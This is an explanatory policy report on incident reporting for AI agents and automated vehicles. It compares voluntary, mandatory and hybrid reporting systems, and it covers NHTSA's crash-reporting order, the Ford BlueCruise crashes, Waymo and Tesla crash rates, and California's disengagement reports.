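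The controllers' program suggests that a public body may not be necessary. A private contractor, CSSI, received the reports and passed them on confidentially, and controllers used it far more than they had used NASA's program. But CSSI did not compete with the controllers or sell them anything. A SAFE member, by contrast, might send details of its worst failure to an organization in which its competitors and suppliers have a say. If SAFE has a private custodian, it will need strict rules about who can read the reports.

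### What would companies get in return?

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, raised a different objection. Pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, and he doubts that lawmakers or voters would offer AI companies the same protection, especially after the July incidents. He also noted that controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot doesn't file a report. An AI oversight body would often have only what companies chose to tell it. He asked what SAFE could offer.

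Accascina called this a "very good point" and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which doesn't exist today. That gives the industry a reason to want SAFE, but it doesn't explain why a particular company would submit a damaging report when it could read everyone else's and withhold its own.

The two halves of Flores's objection are connected, because immunity is worth more to someone who expects to get caught. If a pilot has a 20% chance of getting caught and would face a $10,000 penalty, immunity is worth $2,000 on average. If an AI company facing the same penalty has a 1% chance of getting caught, immunity is worth only $100, which is less than a lawyer would charge to prepare the report.

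SAFE currently offers no formal legal protection. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity companies' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The comparison with cybersecurity is only partly reassuring, because a company that shares details of an attack is usually the victim, whereas a company whose agent attacked somebody else may be liable for the damage. Companies' enthusiasm for a draft is also weak evidence of what they will do when they have something embarrassing to report.

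SAFE would require members to preserve an agent's prompts, actions and permissions, which could increase their legal risk. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that records all this to an aircraft's flight recorder. ASRS, by contrast, relies on people's written accounts and destroys the originals. Detailed logs are much better for finding out why an agent failed, but they are also what an injured party's lawyer would ask for. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* makes this objection and quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company might already have to keep such logs for other reasons, but a written analysis for SAFE would help a lawyer find the relevant entries.

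Lawmakers would not have to offer much protection to match ASRS. Pilots get no immunity for accidents or deliberate violations, so a similar rule for AI would mainly protect reports of near misses and would not protect a company whose agent broke into another company's servers. Lawmakers would need to rethink the requirement of five years without a violation, though, because a company that runs millions of agents could lose its protection after one mistake. Aviation handles companies separately, letting regulated businesses disclose apparent violations directly to the FAA under its *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024).

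Some legislators are willing to offer protection. Moran's bill would keep developers' reports out of court, but it covers only reports that the law would require. ASRS also depends on compulsory rules. Pilots must still file any report that other rules require, and immunity attracts them because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licenses. AI companies often face no comparable penalty, and they may worry more about private lawsuits, which a waiver like the FAA's would not prevent.

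## The case for combining both and adding independent monitoring

US aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report serious accidents, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Some researchers want a similar system for AI. Companies would have to report severe events, and people who voluntarily reported near misses would get some protection. Users and other outsiders could also send reports, and an independent body would investigate the worst cases.

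In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports about events the law doesn't cover, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All three kinds would go to an outside body. A national standard would set the minimum contents of a report, and individual agencies could adapt it. A separate agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents, using automatic records similar to those from an aircraft's flight recorder.

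Their main evidence against relying on voluntary reporting comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over roughly the same period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 incidents from the state. The voluntary system was meant for the most serious events, which probably explains part of the gap, but the totals don't show how much.

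A mandate alone can miss some failures, because lawmakers can't list every kind in advance. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of harms that developers must report, then revising it as reports come in. Voluntary reports from users could reveal harms that the first list left out.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie, director of US AI governance at the nonprofit The Future Society, proposes mandatory reporting of deaths, disruptions to critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Under this proposal, the electricity company in the earlier example probably wouldn't have to report that a woman went to hospital after its AI agent cut off her power. Her daughter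 could still report it, and the clerk who stopped a similar order against a man on home dialysis could report that near miss.

### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions. The last two columns below apply those dimensions to the two main parts of a combined system.

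| Dimension | Options | Duty to report severe events | Protected channel for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Companies report to a regulator | Employees and companies report to a body that cannot punish them |
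| Type of incidents reported | Safety, rights or security | Those the law lists | Any |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events | Everything short of harm |
| Enforcement of reporting | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open or confidential | Confidential or anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Audit or regulatory action | Information sharing |

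"Level of risk materialization" means how far a fault has progressed toward causing harm. The agent's failure to read scanned letters is a hazard. It becomes a situation when a customer with a scanned letter falls behind on her bills. The canceled order against the man on dialysis is a near miss, and the woman's hospital admission is a harm event.

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. People are less likely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them, which is the main argument for separate channels. Legal duties generally cover severe harm, and near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Most of the safety systems they studied don't accept reports of rights violations such as discrimination, so a reporting system for AI could not simply copy them.

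The comparison also suggests that outsiders add information companies don't have. Reports of pesticide poisoning, for example, come from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, poison control centers and others. According to Wei and Heim, air traffic employees in the wildlife collision study mentioned earlier supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

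They deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their comparison is a better guide to how to build a reporting system than to whether one is worth the money.

### Who should receive the reports?

A regulator can demand a report and punish a company that doesn't send one. The threat of punishment may also make companies more careful. In one study cited by Wei and Heim, identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. But the same threat makes companies less candid. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make themselves look bad.

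An investigative body separate from the regulator has less power but may learn more. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), the agency determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It can't order anyone to make them; for road vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has that power. Outside experts and companies can take part in NTSB investigations, and Wei and Heim say that access to the findings encourages them to cooperate. The law also requires companies to report significant accidents to the NTSB, so a reporting duty can work even when the regulator isn't the only recipient.

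The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a confidential AI reporting hub, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate AI companies. Only government agencies would have access to sensitive technical details. If those agencies included regulators, companies might be no more candid with the hub than with the regulators.

Even a trusted, neutral recipient may not attract many reports. NASA also runs a confidential system for railroads, modeled on its aviation program, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit. Developers compete intensely, and the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs. A combined system would still receive the reports of severe incidents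 that the law required.

### Checking the reports against the logs

Every channel described so far depends on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should also collect data on how people use AI. They want to link information about which applications and industries use a model, how people use those applications, and what harm follows.

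Suppose the state asks each electricity company how many homes with medical letters on file its AI agent disconnected last month. One company disconnected 40 and reported two hospital admissions, while another disconnected 35 and reported none. The second company may have been lucky, or it may have missed some admissions. The state can check by contacting the 35 households, even though nobody has complained. It also learns how many households the disconnections put at risk.

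Stein and colleagues suggest starting with simple figures, such as the number of users, the amount of use by industry and region, and how often applications let a model use tools like a web browser. Companies that host models could supply many of these figures, including for models developed elsewhere. But nobody could easily collect them from people who run a model on their own computers.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), little of this information is public, though Anthropic and OpenAI have released summary statistics. In a 2024 transparency index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, major developers averaged 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use, their lowest score in any area.

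Governments may need new powers to get the data. Stein and colleagues point to a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires businesses using high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control. These logs make an investigation possible, but investigators still need the authority to read them. *The Law of Stop* also cites the Future Society's recommendation for a legal right of access to incident data.

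Privacy is a serious obstacle, because people put personal information into their prompts. Totals reveal less about individuals, but they would not show that the agent had missed a scanned letter. One compromise is to collect totals routinely and open individual logs only during an investigation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach to incident reports, with different levels of detail for the public, researchers reproducing a failure, and courts.

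Logs also have gaps. The electricity company's logs would not show the woman's hospital admission. Linking the logs to hospital records would resemble active monitoring of medicines, in which researchers search health records for unreported harm.

### Could a company hide an accident in the confidential channel?

The electricity company might describe the woman's case as a near miss, send it through the protected channel, and later say it had reported the problem. Stein and colleagues warn that when governments have offered full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety.

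Lawmakers could reduce the risk by having the type of event determine how a company must report it. A company would have to report a hospital admission to the regulator, whatever else it had filed. NASA already treats accident reports in a similar way. The law could also protect the confidential report itself while leaving the logs and other evidence available to investigators.

Some cases would still be borderline, since the company might argue that the woman would have gone to hospital anyway and the AI agent had not contributed. Her daughter's report would give the regulator a reason to look into that claim. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments support independent incident databases, partly to cross-check companies' reports. It also suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits from regulators for companies that disclose near misses.

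Limiting protection makes it harder to hide an accident, but it may also discourage honest reports. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that AI incident reporting could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a good system would reduce that risk, because a company that made improvements after learning from other companies' incidents would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. This argument works well for companies that make the improvements, but if a company read about a fault and ignored it, the same records would help anyone suing it.

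### Would several channels split the data?

Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. If AI reporting requirements overlapped in the same way, the electricity company, the clerk and the daughter might each report the same failure to a different agency, and officials could count it three times.

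Supporters reply that several channels can feed one database. The US cybersecurity agency accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports through a single web portal, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The FAA's wildlife database combines reports from one main system and at least ten others. CSET's 2025 follow-up to the hybrid proposal lists standard components for mandatory reports that voluntary and citizen reports could also use. A shared form would help, but people would still have to agree on how to classify AI incidents.

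Confidentiality makes the reports harder to combine. Without names and other identifying details in the clerk's report, it may be impossible to tell whether it describes the same case as the daughter's. The body that receives the reports could look for matches before removing those details, but clerks and companies would then have to trust it with their names for longer.

### Who would read the reports?

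Reviewing reports is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits would probably be much larger, but an agency still needs the budget first. Investigations take more staff time than reading reports, and the NTSB says it is handling more than 1,000 investigations in the United States.

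Near misses could add a lot of work. One healthcare estimate cited by Wei and Heim is that up to 300 occur for every event that causes harm. If an AI agency received 200 severe reports a year and 300 near-miss reports for each, reading the 60,000 near-miss reports at half an hour each would take about 17 full-time employees. Investigating the 200 severe events at 500 hours each would take about 56 more. These workloads are made up, but they show how an agency could read every report and still not have enough investigators.

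Narrow reporting duties and less detailed reports on minor events would help. Thierer also favors concentrating on critical incidents. Bommasani and colleagues add that online forms and automated processing could reduce the work. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin by cataloguing incidents that are already public, which would give them some experience before taking on a larger system.

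Outsiders also need a way to tell whether officials are doing anything with the reports. The criteria for judging reporting systems in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether the law requires reports and, separately, whether officials have published any record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific AI incident.

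## Do legal duties produce complete reports? US crash reporting for automated vehicles

Crash reporting for automated vehicles is one of the longest-running tests of a legal duty to report AI failures. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The reports appear fairly complete for robotaxis, whose operators monitor their fleets closely. They are much less complete for driver assistance in privately owned cars, mainly because carmakers often don't know a crash has happened.

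### What companies must report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. As of May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. Individual drivers have no duty to report.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which contains the current rules, can make a crash reportable if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without that window, a carmaker could say that a human had been driving if a driver-assistance system switched off a second before the car hit a parked truck. A failed attempt to turn the system on also counts. A crash can be reportable even if the automated vehicle touched nothing, for example if somebody alleges that a robotaxi braked suddenly and made two other cars collide.

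The deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, which the order defines broadly. A company has notice once it receives information about a crash from any source and in any form, including a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call. It can't wait until it has verified the facts. Under a rule like this, the electricity company in the earlier example would have had notice as soon as the daughter called. But the order doesn't require companies to look for crashes, or for more details about the ones they have reported.

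The triggers depend on the type of automation:

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system (ADS) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
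| Any vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage probably exceeded $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage was smaller, but the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

The five days are calendar days. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the month after the company receives notice of a crash. If the company later learns something important about a severe crash, such as a worse injury, it must file an update on the same monthly schedule.

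NHTSA publishes the reports without personal details. Companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative, a written account of the crash. NHTSA tells companies to keep these requests narrow, but it withholds the information while its chief counsel considers the request.

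A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty. Each violation can cost it as much as $27,874 a day, but the maximum for a series of connected violations is $139,356,994. The penalty for one late report would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, but the penalties for 100 late reports would reach it in about 50 days. The penalties therefore matter most to a company that repeatedly fails to report.

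### Voluntary programs gave NHTSA less

Before the order, NHTSA mostly asked companies to volunteer information. Its 2017 guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, encouraged developers to publish assessments of their own safety practices. According to Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration 2021*, a collection of the agency's notices, NHTSA later cut its estimate of the work involved from 86,100 hours to 12,000, partly because it expected less frequent responses.

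In 2020, NHTSA started AV TEST, which let companies and local governments share information about test sites on a public online map. The map could show residents that a company was testing in their city, but companies could take part without reporting their crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the agency's earlier sources of prompt crash reports as "limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers". The agency's older early warning rules required only quarterly reports that did not identify vehicles with automation.

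NHTSA proposed another voluntary program, AV STEP, in January 2025. Participants would have accepted independent assessments and shared operating data in return for access to a special route to exemptions from vehicle standards, which matters to companies that want to build cars without steering wheels. Like immunity for pilots, this access would have given companies a practical reason to share information. NHTSA later withdrew the proposal, leaving the mandatory order as its main source of crash reports from these companies.

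### What changed in 2025

NHTSA sent the first version of the order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). An amendment in August 2021 moved reporting to an online portal but did not change the order's substance. NHTSA amended the order again in 2023 and more extensively in 2025. The latest version took effect on June 16, 2025.

| | Previous version | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
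| Deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving vulnerable road users | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days and update if there is important new information |
| Minor ADS crashes | Report all of them | Report only those that meet the damage or collision criteria |
| Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing | Report | Report only if another trigger applies |
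| Crashes that several companies know about | Each company may have to report | Usually only one company reports |
| Months with nothing to report | File a report saying so | File nothing |

NHTSA had found the one-day deadline hard to justify. Its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about especially serious crashes. Duplicate reports had sometimes confused investigators, who did not realize that the reports described crashes they already knew about.

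One disadvantage of ending monthly "nothing to report" filings is that a company can now hide a crash by filing nothing, which looks the same as having no crashes to report. Under the old version, a company that knew of a crash and filed "nothing to report" would have made a false statement.

The changes also distort trends. A robotaxi company with 40 minor scrapes in each of May and July 2025 might report all 40 for May but only 15 for July.

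### What the reports cost

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies. In its May 2026 renewal request, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency estimated that companies would submit 9,574 reports a year:

| Type of report | Estimated number per year |
|---|---|
| First reports of Level 2 crashes | 3,704 |
| Five-day reports of ADS crashes | 2,810 |
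| Monthly reports of less severe ADS crashes | 2,615 |
| Updates | 445 |

NHTSA expects each report to take two hours, including an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. It estimates a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The labor would cost about $2.4 million, an average of roughly $22,000 per company, though companies with more crashes would pay more. Some commenters questioned these estimates, but NHTSA kept them, arguing that most reports are straightforward and companies now have years of practice.

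The estimate covers the cost of paperwork but not of equipment that would detect more crashes, because the order doesn't require companies to install any.

NHTSA's analysts need about 15 minutes to screen most reports. At that rate, screening 9,574 reports would take about 2,400 hours, slightly more than a full-time employee works in a year. Complicated cases would take longer, and this estimate doesn't include full investigations.

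NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order but wanted to change it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order. The agency refused, saying that reports about those systems had informed "numerous" investigations.

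Other commenters wanted companies to report near misses and total mileage, and wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA turned down these requests too, saying that near misses and mileage would add to companies' work and that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. The agency already compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. That can expose some missing crashes, but it works poorly if the police report doesn't mention that driver assistance was on.

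The 2025 version of the order expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued. NHTSA says it plans to make the order a permanent regulation, but it had not published a proposal when it requested the renewal. A regulation would be harder for a later administration to drop, and the rulemaking process would give companies and safety groups another chance to argue about what it should cover.

### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

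On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of a San Antonio highway. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars on a highway in Philadelphia, and both of their drivers died. The Ford drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets people take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road.

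These crashes met the order's criteria, but Ford didn't know about them at first. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Ford then told NHTSA, as the order required. Its deadline started only when it had notice, so it could comply even though NHTSA heard about the deaths weeks after the crashes.

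Many modern cars can send information to their manufacturers wirelessly, a technology known as telematics. Ford's cars had telematics, but the data they sent did not include whether an airbag had deployed. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically, but the crash data Ford received did not show whether BlueCruise was on, because Ford had not designed the system to send that information.

The cars also recorded some data on board, but those records had gaps. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to capture the crash, and investigators could not determine why. In Philadelphia, the module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. The NTSB needed Ford's help to read the data, and says that without that help neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on in either car.

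Ford's other reports suggest this was a general weakness. The company reported 35 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16, and telematics for at most two.

Tesla reported 2,439 crashes over the same period, about 85% of the Level 2 total. The next-highest total was 99, and nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten crashes each. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses crashes involving other manufacturers' cars, since more than half of new cars from several major carmakers now have the features needed for Level 2 driving.

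That conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't show how many crashes are missing. Tesla drivers may use driver assistance more often than other drivers, or Tesla's system may crash more often. To separate these explanations, investigators would need the distance driven with each system on and a second source of crash reports, such as police records matched to vehicle data. NHTSA doesn't routinely collect either.

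Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as KVIA reported. The NTSB found that both Ford drivers had failed to respond to the road ahead and that the one in Philadelphia was impaired and speeding, but it also criticized BlueCruise's driver monitoring and Ford's crash detection. Even when drivers make mistakes, a regulator needs the missing data to learn whether the system makes such mistakes more likely.

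In April 2026 letters, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes automatically. NTSB also wants these cars to record whether the system was on, what warnings it gave and whether it had a fault. The European Union already requires new passenger cars to record how safety and accident-avoidance systems operated in the 30 seconds before a crash. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider additional recording requirements for partial automation.

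### When more crashes produce fewer reports

Hazel and Juniper are imaginary carmakers. In one year, Hazel's driver-assistance system is on in 50 reportable crashes, and its cars automatically notify the company of all 50. Juniper's system is on in 150, but the company relies on customers and news stories and learns of only 20% of the crashes. Hazel files 50 reports and Juniper files 30. Both have complied with the order, but Juniper appears to have fewer crashes than Hazel when it has three times as many.

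Suppose Juniper then installs better telematics and detects 90% of its crashes. If the true number stays at 150, its reports will rise from 30 to 135. A newspaper could easily describe this as a surge in crashes, although the cars are no more dangerous than before. Juniper's executives might foresee that story and postpone the upgrade. A rule requiring every carmaker to detect crashes automatically would remove much of the advantage of detecting fewer of them.

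Adding mileage to the original reports would not fully solve the problem. If people drove 100 million miles with Hazel's system and 600 million with Juniper's, the true rates would be 0.5 crashes per million miles for Hazel and 0.25 for Juniper, making Juniper's system twice as safe. But Juniper's 30 reports would give a rate of 0.05, making its system look ten times as safe. A fair comparison needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and similar crash detection for both systems.

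### What mileage adds

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can request mileage when it opens an investigation. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

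Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo combines this figure with the crashes it reports under the order, then compares the resulting rates with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
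|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles traveled. Waymo excludes freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That adjustment is reasonable. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

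Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes a list of the federal reports it uses, so outsiders can check how it classified the crashes. They still have to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison that uses Waymo's mileage and federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many of those reports describe minor contact that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They found that 22% of incidents involving highly automated vehicles were definitely or possibly serious enough to report.

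In San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. An average for all four cities can hide real differences between them.

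The study has other limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo didn't use freeways without a driver during the study period, and that empty robotaxis have no passengers to injure, which can lower their injury rate. Judging each narrative also leaves room for error. But some drivers don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, so this part of the method may make Waymo look worse than it is. Together, the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on the kinds of streets where they operated, but they don't show that other companies' cars are equally safe.

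*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. For example, if 30% of human drivers' crashes happen at intersections but only 10% of driverless vehicles' crashes do, driverless vehicles may be relatively good at handling intersections. This method can include every company that reports, but it doesn't show whose vehicles crash most often, because the percentages could be the same whether a company had 100 crashes or 10,000 over the same distance.

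IIHS wants national reporting of both crashes and mileage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) says the federal monitoring system needs improvement, even though the IIHS study found that Waymo performed well. Reading thousands of narratives by hand will become less practical as robotaxi fleets grow.

### What Tesla publishes and withholds

Tesla also publishes crash rates, but they are much harder to interpret. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and gave a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a car using Autopilot is about nine times as safe as an average car.

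That comparison doesn't isolate Autopilot's effect on safety, though Autopilot could still make driving safer. Drivers have often used the system on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Tesla's figure generally counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the national average includes many less severe crashes.

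Tesla's figures also differ from Waymo's because they reflect both Autopilot and a driver who is supposed to prevent crashes when it makes a mistake, while Waymo's cover trips with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of impact, a much shorter window than the order's 30 seconds. Tesla has since published separate figures for highways and other roads for its more advanced system, which helps with one of these problems.

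The federal database could help outsiders check Tesla's claims, but for years Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the written narratives in its crash reports confidential. The public could see that a Tesla had hit a fixed object, for example, but not how the driver and the system had behaved beforehand. Because Tesla files most of the Level 2 reports, its redactions removed the narratives from much of the public Level 2 data.

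IIHS could not have done its Waymo study the same way with those reports, because its researchers used narratives to decide which crashes were serious enough to include. A company may have a legitimate reason to protect technical details, but the order lets companies redact particular words within a narrative, so protecting a trade secret doesn't necessarily require withholding the whole narrative.

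NHTSA can still read the full reports, so the redactions mainly affect researchers, journalists, customers and state governments. Commenters including Virginia's and Texas's transportation departments raised concerns about public access or the accuracy of the data. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving confidential information to states, but that it will keep reviewing whether it can release more.

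### What NHTSA has done with the reports

A few reports can be enough to start an investigation. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after it identified four reports of similar crashes filed under the order. In each case, a car using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system had crashed after entering an area where sun glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian.

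Reports about Waymo contributed to a recall. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents in which Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, or had appeared to disobey traffic controls. It had learned of some incidents through the order and others from public accounts. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles to make them less likely to hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The cars had this defect despite Waymo's low overall crash rate. A person can usually see a chain across a driveway, but a software error that makes a robotaxi miss one may be present in every car in the fleet.

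These cases support NHTSA's argument that incomplete reports can still be useful. They don't show how many other defects the agency missed because manufacturers never learned of crashes or withheld what they knew. NHTSA has investigated Tesla for filing reports months late, and it penalized Cruise, a robotaxi company, for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Greater penalties might discourage companies from delaying reports or withholding information, but they would not have helped Ford learn of the crash in San Antonio.

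## Does a published failure count measure safety? California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report how often a human had to take over from the automation. Unlike the federal crash reports, these annual filings included mileage, so anyone could calculate a failure rate, and journalists used it to rank the companies. The ranking was a poor guide to safety because each company chose its own roads, told its drivers when to take over and decided which takeovers counted. In April 2026, California replaced the filings with reports of particular events.

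### What companies had to report

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, defined a disengagement in its rules as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For driverless cars, the definition covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company had to report a driver grabbing the wheel to avoid a cyclist, but not a driver switching the automation off to park for lunch.

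In its report for 2016, Waymo (2016) gave each car's monthly mileage and listed every reportable disengagement with its month, cause and type of road. When a car detected a failure and handed over control, the company also had to say how long the driver took to respond. Waymo's drivers took 0.9 seconds on average.

The last reports came out in February 2026 and cover more than 9 million test miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). Nearly half of those miles were driverless. The total for 2018 was about 2 million miles (California DMV, 2019).

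But the reports only covered testing on California's public roads. Companies did not have to include simulations, tests in other states, commercial service, or systems below Level 3, which need a driver's constant attention. The commercial exemption became more important as Waymo started carrying paying passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, and its commercial trips were exempt. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to commercial vehicles, but they were still exempt when the DMV published the last reports.

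### From a filing to a league table

Dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gives a single number that is easy to compare. These are the results for seven companies in 2016, using figures from Waymo's report and from Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
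| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Ford | 590 | 3 | 197 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 146 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |
| Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |

Some of these companies drove too few miles for their disengagement rates to be reliable. BMW ranks second because it had one disengagement in 638 miles. If disengagements happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for BMW's true rate runs from one per 115 miles to one per 25,000.

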